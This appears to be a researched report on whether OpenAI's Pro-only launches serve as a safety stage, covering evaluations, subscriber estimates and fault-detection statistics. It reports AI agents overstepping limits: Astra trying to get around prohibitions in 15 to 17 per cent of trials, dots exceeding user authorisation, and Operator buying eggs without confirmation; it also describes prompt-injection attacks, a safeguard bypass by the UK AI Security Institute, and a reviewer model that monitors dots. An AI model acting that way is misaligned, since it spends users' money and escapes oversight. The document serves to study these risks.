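On the questions about practical biological know-how, GPT-5.5 scored below the pooled expert score of 80 per cent when OpenAI did not count refusals as correct answers. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 81.67 per cent, or about 49 of the 60 questions, one more than it needed to match the experts. That difference could easily be luck, but a reader who saw only the base model's result would have concluded that OpenAI's newest system remained below the expert score.

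Pro made a larger difference in a test of general biochemistry. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 30.97 per cent, GPT-5.5 scored 32.32 per cent and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 39.26 per cent. The gain from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.5 Pro was about five times the gain from GPT-5.4 Thinking to GPT-5.5.

OpenAI had decided in advance that an increase of 30 per cent over GPT-5.4 Thinking would call for further investigation. It measured the increase in percentage points, so Pro's gain of 8.29 points was far below the threshold. In relative terms, Pro's score was about 27 per cent higher, which is much closer to 30. The test covers general knowledge that tends to accompany dangerous abilities and does not measure those abilities directly, so the result does not show that Pro was dangerous. The difference in scores does show that the base model's score was a poor guide to Pro's on this test.

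GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro both scored slightly higher than earlier models on CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity test. OpenAI did not run the hacking puzzles on Pro because GPT-5.5 had already reached the top of the scale, so the puzzles could not have shown a difference between the two models.

None of this changed the safeguards. OpenAI already treated GPT-5.5 as having high capability in biology and cybersecurity, and rated it below critical in cybersecurity. The safety of selling Pro therefore depended largely on how well the safeguards worked, as the two researchers had assumed about GPT-5.4 Pro. Before the launch, the UK AI Security Institute spent six hours developing a single technique that got past GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then strengthened the safeguards, but the institute couldn't check the final setup because the version it received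 was misconfigured. The final version did block all the serious cyber bypasses that outside testers had found in OpenAI's own campaigns. If the same safeguards protect GPT-5.5 and Pro, anyone who gets past them on Pro can use the more capable system.

### GPT-5.6 and GPT-6

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) replaces single scores with curves that show how performance changes as a model spends more effort on a problem. This partly meets Mowshowitz's request, since a reader can see whether a dangerous ability is still growing at the highest setting. In the introduction, OpenAI lists three models (Sol, Terra and Luna) but no Pro version. The curves also cannot fully replace a test of Pro, because spending more effort on one attempt is different from running several attempts in parallel.

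When OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 in August, it said it had measured dangerous capabilities at the maximum effort level, to find the upper limit, and safety behaviour at the lowest level available to users, because that level reflected the vast majority of use. The safety results are therefore least representative of what Pro subscribers experience when they pick the most intensive setting.

GPT-6 Astra followed in September. OpenAI released Astra Pro to Pro, Business and Enterprise customers, but its launch tables have no column for Astra Pro and show the best score at any level of effort. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) opens with a long safety summary that does not mention Astra Pro. By the end of September, OpenAI had added appendices to the card on two smaller models and on dots, but the card's list of changes showed no appendix on Astra Pro.

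OpenAI had already rated Astra critical in cybersecurity, the highest level, so separate tests of Astra Pro could not have raised that rating. They could have raised the biology rating, which was high for Astra. OpenAI checked whether Astra had reached critical in biology with four tests of designing or predicting biological changes, and Astra stayed below the threshold on all of them.

Refusals made some of Astra's other biology results hard to interpret. On the 60 questions about practical know-how, it scored 63.33 per cent, or 90 per cent if OpenAI counted every refusal as correct. Its real ability could lie anywhere between those figures, a range much wider than the gap between GPT-5.5 Pro and the experts. Running the same test on Astra Pro would not narrow that range unless OpenAI used a version trained to refuse less.

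OpenAI did account for repeated attempts when testing resistance to misuse. In one test, an automated attacker could try many times to get harmful help from Astra, which passed only if it stayed safe every time. The 4/4 test that OpenAI had used to advertise o1 pro mode likewise required success on every attempt. The misuse test measures how well the model resists a persistent attacker, but not how a pro setting chooses when one of its own attempts is unsafe.

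A short report on each pro setting would fit OpenAI's habits. In late November 2026, its *Deployment safety* web page, which lists its system cards, showed recent documents on an image generator, a voice model, GPT-6 Cyber and several minor model updates, but none of the recent titles mentioned a pro setting.

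## Whether Pro subscribers are few and expert

If OpenAI relies on a Pro launch to find faults that its own tests missed, the number and skill of subscribers matter. A small group limits the harm from a fault, and skilled users should notice more faults. Pro subscribers probably number in the hundreds of thousands. There is fairly good evidence that they are a small fraction of paying users, but very little that they are experts.

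### How many people subscribe

OpenAI's public subscriber totals combine Pro with cheaper plans. Estimates of Pro's share come from an internal OpenAI forecast that The Information obtained and from two analyses of consumer purchases, Earnest Analytics' *ChatGPT Pro sales are off to a strong start in 2025* (2025) and Frommer's *Claude is getting consumers to spend real money on AI* (2026).

| Period | Pro's share of paying customers | Basis | How firm |
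|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 0.7% | Earnest Analytics' transaction data | Measured in a sample, a month after launch |
| 2025 | Under about 1.3% | Calculated from OpenAI's forecast | Depends on leaked figures |
| March 2026 | About 1% to 2.5% | Calculated from Frommer's figure for average spending | Rough, and for the US only |
| End of 2026 | Under 1% | OpenAI's forecast | A prediction that predates the $100 plan |

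Earnest Analytics also found that Pro brought in 5.8 per cent of OpenAI's consumer sales. If 0.7 per cent of customers paid $200 for Pro and everybody else paid $20 for Plus, Pro would bring in about 6.6 per cent of sales, which is close to Earnest's figure. The early estimate that Pro earned at least $25 million a month implies at least 125,000 subscribers at $200 each.

By July 2025 about 35 million people paid for Plus or Pro, according to The Information. Reuters relayed the report in the Cyprus Mail (2025) but could not verify it. If Pro's share was still 0.7 per cent, about 245,000 of these subscribers were on Pro.

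In early 2026 OpenAI forecast that it would have 122 million consumer subscribers that year, and that the number on Pro would double but stay below 1 per cent of the total. That implies fewer than about 1.2 million Pro subscribers after the doubling and fewer than about 610,000 before it. *OpenAI Projects ChatGPT Plus subscriptions to drop by 80%* (Zitron, 2026) puts the 2025 totals at 44 million on Plus and 3 million on Go. With those totals, 610,000 Pro subscribers would be about 1.3 per cent of subscribers, the figure in the table.

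Frommer reports that the average paying OpenAI customer in the United States spent $22 in March 2026. If every customer had paid either $20 for Plus or $200 for Pro, about 1.1 per cent would have been on Pro. If a fifth had instead paid $8 for Go, the Pro share would have been about 2.4 per cent. A month earlier, OpenAI had reported more than 50 million consumer subscribers worldwide, and 1.1 per cent of 50 million is 550,000.

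Anthropic's customers spent $63 on average that month. Frommer infers that Anthropic had persuaded many more of its customers to buy plans at $100 or $200, or to pay for extra use. A high price therefore doesn't guarantee that a plan will have few subscribers. Pro was small because few ChatGPT users wanted what it offered at that price, and OpenAI was trying to change that.

### How the first group has grown

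In April 2026, OpenAI introduced a $100 plan with the same models as the $200 plan and five times as much use of Codex as Plus, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new $100 ChatGPT Pro plan targets Claude Max* (2026). Until the end of May, new subscribers got ten times as much as Plus. OpenAI has not published how many people bought the plan. CBS News' *Here's who is spending money on AI subscriptions* cites data from the American bank PNC showing that the vast majority of households paying for AI still spent about $20 a month. Pro subscribers were probably a small minority, but there may have been many more of them than OpenAI had forecast.

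In December 2026 OpenAI announced its latest total of more than 100 million paying subscribers, but this figure does not show whether Pro subscribers are few and expert. It includes business plans, and OpenAI did not say how many subscribers were individuals (Faisal, 2026, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*).

In 2025 Plus had at least 70 times as many subscribers as Pro, so extending a product from Pro to Plus opened it to a far larger group. OpenAI expected Plus to shrink to about 9 million subscribers in 2026 as people moved to the cheaper Go plan. If that happened, Plus may have ended the year with only seven or eight times as many subscribers as Pro. Zitron doubted that Go could grow as fast as the forecast required, and OpenAI has not released the figures needed to tell whether he was right.

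Several launches also included organisations. OpenAI had more than 9 million paying business users in February 2026, far more than the likely number of Pro subscribers. When it opened ChatGPT Work on the web to Pro, Enterprise and Edu together, employees and students may have outnumbered Pro subscribers. Most of those employees and students would have had access through their workplace or place of study rather than by choosing an expensive plan.

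Pro-first launches vary in size, and OpenAI set no maximum for either Operator or dots. Operator started with perhaps a hundred thousand people or fewer because it was limited to the United States, while dots could have reached a million or more on their first day.

### Income, enthusiasm and expertise

A person with a $200-a-month software subscription is probably well off, has an employer who pays for it, or wants the product very much. None of these makes someone an expert, although experts may be more common among Pro subscribers than among ChatGPT users in general.

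Indirect evidence makes it plausible that Pro subscribers have relatively high incomes. PNC found that only about 2 per cent of American households paid for any AI subscription, and that many of them had above-average incomes. At $2,400 a year, the original Pro plan must have been too expensive for many people who could afford Plus.

There is better evidence that Pro subscribers are enthusiastic. Altman said within weeks of the launch that they used the product more than OpenAI had expected. Shortform (2026), summarising a podcast interview with Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, reports that free users averaged seven interactions a day, Plus subscribers three times as many (about 21) and Pro subscribers eleven times as many (about 77). Fortune (2026) quotes Friar as saying that "frontier users" use seven times as much "intelligence" as the average user, largely for coding and deep research,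 but she did not say that these were Pro subscribers.

The main evidence that Pro subscribers are experts is the launch post, in which OpenAI described the intended buyers as people who use "research-grade intelligence" every day. OpenAI checked credentials for the ten free grants, whose named recipients included a geneticist at Harvard who looks for genes behind rare diseases and a professor who studies ageing and cancer immunotherapy. But those ten people were fewer than one in 12,000 of Pro's early members, even by the lowest estimate, and the other subscribers needed only a means of payment.

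Subject knowledge also helps readers catch only some errors. An immunologist reading a deep research report on immunology would probably notice an invented finding, but might miss one in a report on tax law. People often ask for a report because they do not know the subject, which makes it hard for them to check what the report says.

Finding security faults takes another kind of skill. To recognise a prompt injection, a user may have to watch an agent's steps, notice an action nobody requested and work out which web page caused it. Professional red teamers do this deliberately, but a busy executive with the same subscription may see only that the task failed and start it again.

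Skilled prompting can even hide faults. In OpenAI's tests, Operator usually found a concert hall only when the prompt contained detailed hints. The same agent would therefore mostly work for an engineer who has learned to write detailed prompts but mostly fail for a beginner on Plus.

### What the usage studies leave out

OpenAI publishes a lot of data on how people use ChatGPT, but almost none of it separates Pro from other plans. Its *Signals individual data* (2026) combines messages from Free, Go, Plus and Pro accounts, except in a chart of how likely a message on each plan is to concern work. The chart could show whether Pro subscribers use ChatGPT more for their jobs, but not whether they are experts, because a work message can come from a biologist, an estate agent or a copywriter. The data also exclude Codex, so they miss much of the technical work that Pro subscribers do.

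An earlier OpenAI study, *How People Use ChatGPT*, covered the Free, Plus and Pro plans together. Citing the study, The Information reported that 73 per cent of messages were unrelated to work by mid-2025, and that only 4.2 per cent of users used the chatbot for coding.

These averages are very weak evidence about Pro subscribers, because there are so few of them. If 245,000 of ChatGPT's roughly 700 million weekly users in July 2025 had Pro, and each sent eleven times as many messages as a free user, they would still have sent less than 0.5 per cent of all messages. Even if every Pro subscriber had been a programmer, the overall figures would not have changed much.

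The study also excluded people who had opted out of letting OpenAI train on their messages, according to The Decoder's *New data from OpenAI and Anthropic show how people actually use ChatGPT*. Lawyers, doctors and engineers who handle confidential material have good reason to opt out, so the data may undercount the professionals OpenAI had in mind for Pro.

### Whether the price stops attackers

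Mowshowitz's point that anyone can pay the $200 is strongest for attackers with money. A criminal group that expects to steal $50,000 will not give up over a $200 fee, and since April 2026 the fee has been as low as $100. OpenAI sells Pro only by the month, so an attacker risks no more than one month's payment on each account. Replacing ten banned accounts would cost $2,000 on the $200 plan.

The price works better against people who make a little money from each of many accounts. Suppose a spammer earns $50 from an account before OpenAI closes it. The spammer makes $30 per account on the $20 Plus plan but loses $150 on a $200 plan. A high price also deters pranksters and people who are merely curious about what they could get away with.

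OpenAI could use payment records to link several accounts to one card, and the police could use them to trace someone after a crime. That may deter people who fear being caught. But the records do not show what a customer plans to do, and a stolen card points to the wrong person. Customers can also subscribe through Apple or Google, whose app stores then handle the billing.

OpenAI's rules forbid Pro subscribers to share their login details, resell access or extract data automatically, and the company can restrict accounts for misuse. The rules on sharing and reselling also affect how many people have access, because a whole office can use one shared subscription. A ban limits repeated misuse, such as a long fraud campaign, but comes too late when a single answer is enough to do harm. OpenAI can use identity checks, which it requires for some other products, to judge beforehand whether to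 trust a customer, but it cannot judge this from a payment or a ban.

The price also keeps out people who might have helped. A graduate student in computer security could be very good at finding faults in an agent but unable to spend $200 a month on it. The two researchers who looked for safety tests of GPT-5.4 Pro named cost as the main obstacle to independent testing. A high price could discourage more testers than serious attackers, because an attacker may expect to earn the fee back and a volunteer tester usually does not.

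### How much a smaller group reduces exposure

Counting subscribers overstates how much a Pro launch limits risk, because Pro subscribers use the products more. The risk from most faults depends on the number of tasks in which they could occur.

Suppose Pro has 1 per cent as many users as Plus, and each runs 12 times as many tasks. Exposure on Pro is then

0.01 × 12 = 0.12

or 12 per cent of exposure on Plus. Starting with Pro avoids 88 per cent of the exposure that a launch to Plus alone would bring, although it avoids 99 per cent of the users.

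Both numbers are assumptions. The 1 per cent is reasonable for 2025. The factor of 12 may be too high for ordinary chat, since Friar's figures imply that Pro subscribers were less than four times as active as Plus subscribers, which would lower exposure to about 4 per cent. It may be too low for agents, since the $200 plan allowed 20 times as much use as Plus in 2026, and exposure would reach 20 per cent if people on both plans used their full allowance.

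If OpenAI's forecast for 2026 was right, however, Pro would have up to 13 per cent as many users as Plus. If each Pro user ran 12 times as many tasks as a Plus user, Pro users would run up to about 1.6 times as many tasks as all Plus subscribers. Releasing a product to Pro first would then have excluded millions of people without keeping its initial use small.

Heavy use also concentrates the harm on fewer people. Someone who has seen an agent make a mistake can watch it more closely or stop using it, which should prevent some later harm. But people who pay for Pro may connect more valuable accounts, so each mistake could do more harm.

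### The chance of finding a rare fault

OpenAI can find a fault through the same tasks that expose people to it. The chance that a fault occurs at least once in a given number of independent tasks follows the same formula as a model's chance of succeeding at least once over repeated attempts. The table applies this formula to a fault that occurs once in a million tasks, and its last column assumes that OpenAI learns of one case in five.

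| Tasks | Chance that the fault occurs | Chance that OpenAI hears about it |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10% | 2% |
| 1 million | 63% | 18% |
| 3 million | 95% | 45% |
| 15 million | Nearly 100% | 95% |

A fault that occurs about once in a million tasks still matters in a popular product. If 35 million subscribers each ran ten tasks a month, it would occur about 350 times a month.

Deep research was limited to Pro for 23 days, which was probably too short a time to find such a fault reliably. If 125,000 subscribers had each asked for ten reports a month, they would have received about 960,000 reports in that time. There would have been a 62 per cent chance that the fault occurred and a 17 per cent chance that OpenAI heard about it. More common faults would have been easy to find. A fault that occurred once in every 10,000 reports would have appeared nearly a hundred times.

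If a fault has not occurred in 3 million independent tasks, OpenAI can be 95 per cent confident that the fault occurs in fewer than one in a million. This holds only for tasks like those it has seen. A subscriber who gives an agent the same grocery order every week adds much less information than the same number of independent tasks would.

### People who are missing from Pro

The calculation assumes that a fault is equally likely in everybody's tasks. The fault might instead occur in one in a thousand tasks run by beginners and never in anyone else's. In that case, if no beginners subscribe to Pro, even 100 million tasks will not reveal it. If beginners run just 0.1 per cent of the tasks, a million tasks include 1,000 of theirs, and the chance that the fault occurs at least once is again about 63 per cent. Having a few people from a group is therefore much better than having none. Statisticians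 can also give extra weight to a group with few members in a sample, but not to a group with none.

Beginners are probably rare on Pro, because most people would try a free or $20 plan before a $200 one. Beginners make different mistakes from experienced users. They may not know that an agent can follow instructions written on a web page, or they may approve a purchase because they think the confirmation is a formality.

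Teenagers are probably even rarer, since few have $200 a month to spend, although some may use a parent's account. OpenAI's public usage data would not show how they fare either, because Signals leaves out anyone who has given an age under 18 and does not report on small groups (OpenAI, 2026). The company may have better information internally.

People in crisis are a harder case. Wealthy professionals have crises too, so some of the hundreds of thousands of subscribers will be in one. But someone desperate is more likely to open the free version than to buy Pro, and existing subscribers may use Pro mainly for work. Harm to people in crisis is also hard to detect, because someone who takes dangerous advice may not realise it was wrong. The chance of a report could therefore be far below the one in five assumed above.

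ChatGPT's history shows that early users can differ from later ones. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) describes use spreading "beyond early adopters", with people over 35 sending a growing share of messages and users with typically feminine names becoming a majority of those whose gender the company could infer. The Dominican Republic, Haiti and Tanzania were among the countries that rose furthest in OpenAI's ranking by messages per person, which compares use between countries and does not measure how much it grew. These changes happened across all individual plans, so they are not evidence about Pro in particular. But they suggest that OpenAI would have learned little from its first users about, for instance, faults that appear mainly in Haitian Creole.

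The best reply is that heavy users reach unusual cases sooner. At Friar's rates, a Pro subscriber reaches 1,000 interactions in 13 days, a Plus subscriber in about 48 and a free user in about 143. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* reports that people use ChatGPT for a broader range of tasks over time. So a small group of Pro subscribers might try more kinds of task in a month than a larger group of occasional users. Some of the increase in range may occur because people with few uses for ChatGPT stop using it, leaving those whose interests were broad from the start.

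The reply is convincing for faults that depend on long or complicated use. A dot that has worked for weeks, with access to several accounts and a long record of past instructions, may fail in ways that no new user would see. The reply is much less convincing for faults that depend on who the user is. An experienced subscriber can run thousands of tasks without misunderstanding a confirmation request the way a beginner would. To find those faults before a wider release, OpenAI would have to recruit beginners by some means other than a $200 subscription, such as a waiting list or a paid test panel.

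## What OpenAI learned and changed before widening access

A Pro launch works as a safety stage only if OpenAI acts on what it learns from Pro subscribers' use before giving the product to more people. Operator, deep research and dots are the best test cases because OpenAI presented each launch as a chance to learn from early use. It changed all three products during or just after their Pro-only periods. But it was also running its own tests and releasing new models in those weeks, so any given change may have had nothing to do with Pro subscribers.

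### What OpenAI knew about Operator at launch

Before launching Operator, OpenAI tested it for three risks: harmful user requests, mistakes by the model, and websites designed to mislead it. The results are a baseline, since better scores on the same tests later would suggest that OpenAI had learned something.

OpenAI reported that Operator refused 97 per cent of harmful tasks written for agents, such as buying illegal goods. On a difficult set of harmful chat requests, it responded safely 92 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for GPT-4o. It did worse than GPT-4o on requests involving sexual exploitation, responding safely 70 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for GPT-4o.

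The model's own mistakes were a bigger problem. OpenAI found 13 errors in 100 ordinary tasks, and five of them were hard to reverse. The five were the misdirected email, the misdated medication reminder, a wrong food order, and two cases in which the model removed the labels from many emails at once.

Misleading websites were even harder to defend against. Written instructions alone cut the success rate of known prompt injections only from 62 to 47 per cent, and OpenAI had to make further changes to the model to bring it down to 23 per cent at launch.

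OpenAI rated Operator medium for persuasion and low for cyberattacks, weapons and autonomy. The low ratings for weapons and autonomy were partly due to Operator often miscopying long strings of characters from screenshots. In one biology test, it found the right web page in all ten attempts but never copied the first 60 letters of a genetic sequence correctly. It did better at ordinary browsing, and completed the steps to rent a powerful computer online in 60 per cent of attempts, or 80 per cent with more detailed prompts. A model that read screens more accurately could have scored higher on several of these tests, so OpenAI could not assume that the ratings would apply to Operator's next version.

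### Faults that outsiders reported during the preview

In February 2025, Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler reported that Operator had bought him a dozen eggs for about $31. He had asked it to find cheap eggs, and it ordered them without asking for his approval.

In OpenAI's tests, Operator asked for confirmation in 92 per cent of the cases that called for it. If the same rate applied independently to each purchase, a user who placed 20 orders would have had an 81 per cent chance of at least one going through without Operator asking for confirmation. The true rate for purchases could be higher or lower, because OpenAI averaged its result over 20 categories of risky action.

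Operator's purchase of eggs for Fowler therefore showed little about whether confirmations could fail, but more about how they fail. Operator seems to have treated a request to find something as permission to buy it. OpenAI could have made a new test from this and trained the model against it, but it did not mention the purchase in its later update to the system card or in the launch post for Operator's successor.

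The other fault was the agent's vulnerability to prompt injection. In Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Operator*, a security researcher who paid $200 for a month of Pro to try the agent reported that hostile content on a web page could lead it to reveal a user's private data.

The finding supports one part of the safety case, because a specialist found a serious weakness while relatively few people were using Operator. But the researcher bought a subscription to look for faults, which few Pro subscribers do. OpenAI could have reached people like this by inviting them or by offering a bug bounty, which pays for reports of security faults. It started one when it launched ChatGPT agent in July.

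### Developers and a new model

On 11 March 2025, 47 days after the launch, OpenAI offered Operator's underlying model to selected developers. OpenAI prepared for this first expansion beyond Pro with new red teaming. Testers tried to get around the model's refusals, looked for harmful mistakes outside the web browser, and checked whether the model skipped confirmations. They found that the existing safeguards helped but did not remove the risk.

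The model was also unreliable outside a browser. It scored 38.1 per cent on OSWorld, a test of general computer use. OpenAI advised developers to supervise it and gave them software for running it in an isolated environment, where a mistake could do less damage.

These changes came from tests that OpenAI designed for developers' use of the model. In its March note, OpenAI did not attribute any of them to Pro subscribers' experience. Caution alone also does not easily explain the order of release. OpenAI acknowledged that developers could misuse the model on a larger scale, for example through automated spam or fraud, yet selected developers got it four months before Plus subscribers got any comparable agent. But there may have been few of these developers, and OpenAI could choose them, unlike Plus subscribers.

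In May OpenAI moved Operator from a GPT-4o-based model to one based on o3 and published a new system card. OpenAI listed much the same safeguards as in January: confirmations, supervision on sensitive sites such as email, refusal of the riskiest tasks, and a monitor that pauses the agent when a screen looks suspicious. It had also trained the new model to resist prompt injection.

The new model probably mattered more to users than any adjustment to the old one, but nothing suggests that Pro subscribers prompted the switch. OpenAI had a stronger model available and used it. The switch also made some of the experience with the old model less useful. A fault that appeared in February might have disappeared by June because OpenAI fixed it or because the new model didn't have it. The new model could also have had new faults, and Pro subscribers had less than two months to find them before OpenAI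 replaced the product.

### From Operator to ChatGPT agent

Operator never reached Plus subscribers under its own name, because in July 2025 OpenAI merged it with deep research to make ChatGPT agent.

The clearest lesson from Operator's Pro-only period was that many of the requests people gave it were "better suited for deep research", as OpenAI wrote in *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025). Operator could click and type on websites but could not write a detailed report, while deep research could write the report but could not log in to a site or adjust its filters. Since only Pro subscribers had the Operator site, OpenAI must have learned this largely from them, and it used the finding to design ChatGPT agent, the product that Plus subscribers received.

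OpenAI learned this from use, but it concerns usefulness rather than safety. In an interview in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet*, Isa Fulford of OpenAI made a similar remark about deep research. She said that people often made several requests in one conversation and that this did not always work well. By then Plus subscribers had been using deep research for almost five months, so OpenAI could have learned this from either Plus or Pro users, which makes the remark even weaker evidence about Pro.

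The evidence on safety is less specific. OpenAI wrote that it had strengthened Operator's controls and added safeguards to account for sensitive information, a larger audience and the agent's new ability to run commands on its own computer. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) likewise describes the work as "expanding on robust controls from Operator's research preview". The agent kept Operator's confirmations, supervised use of email and refusal of bank transfers. In the launch post, OpenAI did not name a control that it had changed because of a problem on Pro, or give new rates for errors and confirmations.

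Some of the improvement came from hired testers. VentureBeat reported, under the heading of red-team discoveries, that the agent's resistance to irrelevant instructions in its visual browser rose from 82 to 95 per cent. Its resistance to attempts to extract private data rose from 75 to 78 per cent on one test and from 58 to 67 per cent on another. If these scores are the share of attacks that failed, about a third of the attacks in the hardest test still succeeded.

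OpenAI said in January that it would widen access once it was confident in Operator's safety at scale. In July it described the new agent's "overall risk profile" as higher than Operator's, because the agent had more tools and more people would use it. It still released the agent to Plus, with 40 messages a month instead of Pro's 400. That is consistent with the January statement if OpenAI thought its new safeguards were good enough for the extra risk. But Pro subscribers received the agent only days before Plus subscribers did, so the additions that raised the risk, such as running commands and reading from connected accounts while acting on websites, had no separate trial on Pro.

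As a precaution, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as having high capability in biology and chemistry, as it did with GPT-5 a month later. This was one of the strictest safety decisions at the launch, and it was also unrelated to the Pro preview. OpenAI made it because the model had become more capable.

### Deep research and its prompt-injection tests

OpenAI spent part of the 23 days between the Pro and Plus releases of deep research on extra human and automated testing. In the system card it published at the end of that period, it reported large improvements in resistance to prompt injection, though these did not necessarily result from work done in those three weeks.

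OpenAI tested five kinds of attack, first with instructions hidden in text and then with images included. Each attack was fairly harmless in itself. One, for example, was meant to make the agent end its report with the word "hacked". The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

| What the attack tried to do | Text, research model | Text, launched model | Images, research model | Images, launched model |
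|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make the answer read "hacked" | 4.04% | 0% | 9.38% | 0% |
| Make the answer read "access granted" | 3.13% | 0% | 10.71% | 0% |
| Insert a random location | 3.50% | 0.51% | 18.52% | 2.63% |
| Advertise a website | 3.05% | 0% | 5.41% | 0% |
| Make the agent do an unrelated translation | 1.51% | 0% | 13.51% | 0% |

In total, 30 of 986 text attacks worked on the research model, compared with one of 985 on the launched model. For image attacks, successes fell from 18 of 161 to one of 181. The launched model was clearly more resistant, though the image tests were small. If none of 39 attacks succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 7 per cent.

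The table compares two different models. OpenAI trained the weaker one differently, used it only for research and never released it. The stronger one is the model OpenAI launched, with its safety training. The table therefore measures how much that training and the other protections helped, and the results would be the same if no Pro subscriber had used deep research. OpenAI also listed training against malicious instructions among the work it did before the Pro launch. To show what it learned from Pro use, OpenAI would have needed to compare the 2 February model with the 25 February one.

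OpenAI tested its privacy protections on 55 requests for personal information that it wrote by hand and 200 more that it generated. The version with the protections handled 96 per cent of the first set and 98 per cent of the second correctly, compared with 69 and 78 per cent for a version without them.

### What the extra testing of deep research may have covered

OpenAI did not date most of the tests in the card, so it is unclear which ones it ran during the three weeks. A study of risky advice, such as help with planning an attack, may well be one of them, because it involved both people and automated tests. Red teamers held conversations with several models and ranked the answers by safety. They judged deep research safer than GPT-4o in 59 per cent of comparisons, but safer than o3-mini in only 45 per cent. OpenAI then turned the conversations into an automated test, in which deep research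 gave safe answers 67 per cent of the time, against 61 per cent for o3-mini and 40 per cent for GPT-4o.

The conversations were deliberately difficult, so the scores do not describe ordinary use. The people slightly preferred o3-mini, while the automated test favoured deep research, which shows why OpenAI might want more than one method. OpenAI wrote that its work on deep research had revealed ways to improve its testing, and it may have had disagreements like this in mind.

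OpenAI also noticed that deep research sometimes found published solutions online during its hacking tests. With web access, the agent solved 91 per cent of university-level puzzles within 12 attempts, compared with 55 per cent without it. When OpenAI removed the cases where the agent had found solutions, the success rate on a single attempt fell from 56.8 to 39 per cent, and browsing no longer gave a clear advantage. OpenAI planned to block sites that contained answers and to write new puzzles.

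Red teamers also found that deep research could identify the social media channels of a group with a history of promoting violence. OpenAI cited this as an example of the risk that had led it to update some of its safety rules and train the model further. The finding and the change are what one would expect under the safety case, except that a hired tester found the fault.

OpenAI said it was watching for abuse and would strengthen its privacy protections as it learned how people used deep research. It may well have learned something from Pro subscribers in February, but none of the test results above comes from their use. In the part of the interval it described, OpenAI did extra testing that happened to overlap with the paid launch and could have been done without any subscribers.

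The monthly cap was one reason OpenAI rated deep research a medium risk for persuasion. The company noted that the tool was slow, expensive and subject to low limits, which made it poorly suited to mass propaganda. That reasoning still largely applied when access widened, because Plus subscribers got only 10 reports a month.

### How OpenAI tested dots before any subscriber had one

OpenAI published its safety tests of dots on the day of the Pro launch, as an appendix to the GPT-6 Astra system card. They show that the company had already drawn on evidence from real use by its own staff.

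Each dot has a second model that reviews some of its actions and can block them. To test this reviewer, OpenAI took records of its employees' dots, removed identifying details and edited them so that an action became forbidden. It made 30 such cases for each of six kinds of risk, including spending money without approval and disclosing private data. It also replayed 5,000 unedited requests from employees to see how often the reviewer would have blocked them.

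Prompt injection was a particular concern because a dot reads new emails for weeks without supervision. In an automated test, OpenAI sent 500 simulated emails to a dot in each of 100 trials. A third of the emails, 16,600 in all, were attacks, and none succeeded. In a second test, the attacking model revised one email after each failure, and all 2,638 attempts failed.

Human red teamers were more successful, finding weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive disclosures and asked for confirmation. Before Pro subscribers got access, OpenAI changed the rules for confirmations and retested some of the scenarios, and the changes worked in those. The company conceded that some known vulnerabilities remained, but said that most required a lot of preparation and either very permissive instructions from the user or advanced techniques.

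A few results left clear questions for a trial with real users:

- When a warning prohibited an action, Astra kept trying to get around it in 15 to 17 per cent of trials, whether it had four minutes of simulated time or a year.
- When permission or the scope of a task changed halfway through, dots responded correctly in 45 of 49 trials, including all 17 in which OpenAI changed the permission explicitly.
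- When a dot did several related tasks in a row, it sometimes went beyond what the user had authorised, for instance by carrying information from one task to another. This happened in 8.6 per cent of trials with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7 per cent with ten.

None of the violations in the last test was severe, but the increase still matters because dots are meant to run for a long time. If each extra task had added the same risk, the rate with ten tasks would have been about 16 per cent, so the problem may grow slightly faster than the number of tasks. A Pro subscriber who kept a dot for two months could give it a hundred tasks, so a Pro-only period could show OpenAI something its tests did not cover.

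### What changed while dots were on Pro

OpenAI limited the first release of its agents, called dots, to adults, and individual subscribers needed Pro. Dots were not available to people in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom or Switzerland. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* nevertheless advertised them as "built to handle everything", so people with access could try a very wide range of tasks.

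| Date in 2026 | Change | Who received it first | What OpenAI said about safety or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 October | Text messages between a user and a dot | Pro, US only | Its own models and outside security firms tried to break in |
| November | Cheaper models take over some tasks from GPT-6 Astra | People with dots | Uses less computing power |
| 13 November | Wallet, which lets a dot pay for things | Adults on Pro, US only | The user approves each purchase, for example with a face or fingerprint scan |
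| 20 November | Limited test on Plus | Selected Plus subscribers | – |
| 2 December | Release to Plus and to Europe | Plus and Pro | Models had become more efficient, and dots more reliable |

Text messages and Wallet let dots do more but also gave them more ways to go wrong, and OpenAI added protections with each. OpenAI explained that a dot can exchange texts only with its own user. With Wallet, according to OpenAI's *Примітки до релізу* (2026), the user sees the seller, the items and the total before approving a payment, and the dot never receives the real card number. Because the user must approve the payment, an agent with these limits could not have used Wallet to repeat Operator's mistaken purchase of Fowler's eggs. This does not show that OpenAI designed Wallet in response to Operator's mistakes.

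Pro subscribers in the United States had Wallet for 19 days before OpenAI offered it to Plus subscribers there. OpenAI was thus staging the release of new features within the Pro-only period, as well as the release of the product itself. This made early experience a less useful guide to the final version. For example, somebody who used a dot in October could not have found a fault in Wallet.

The change of models raises the same problem as Operator's move to o3. In September OpenAI tested dots running on GPT-6 Astra. In November it began sending some tasks to GPT-6.1 Terra, and about two weeks before the Plus release it launched GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. OpenAI may have tested the new combination separately, but the September results are for a somewhat different product from the one Plus subscribers received.

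The limited test of dots on Plus that Dent reported in November could include people who would never pay $100 a month, whom a Pro launch could not reach. According to Keverenge, OpenAI chose only some Plus subscribers to take part. The test suggests that OpenAI did not think two months on Pro was enough preparation for Plus, although the company may have wanted to measure the load on its systems rather than look for faults.

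### What OpenAI said when dots reached Plus

The best direct evidence that Pro use improved a product comes from a press briefing before the December release. OpenAI described Pro subscribers as "really eager early adopters" who had helped it make dots more reliable and capable, and said it now had a product that could serve all its Plus subscribers (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*).

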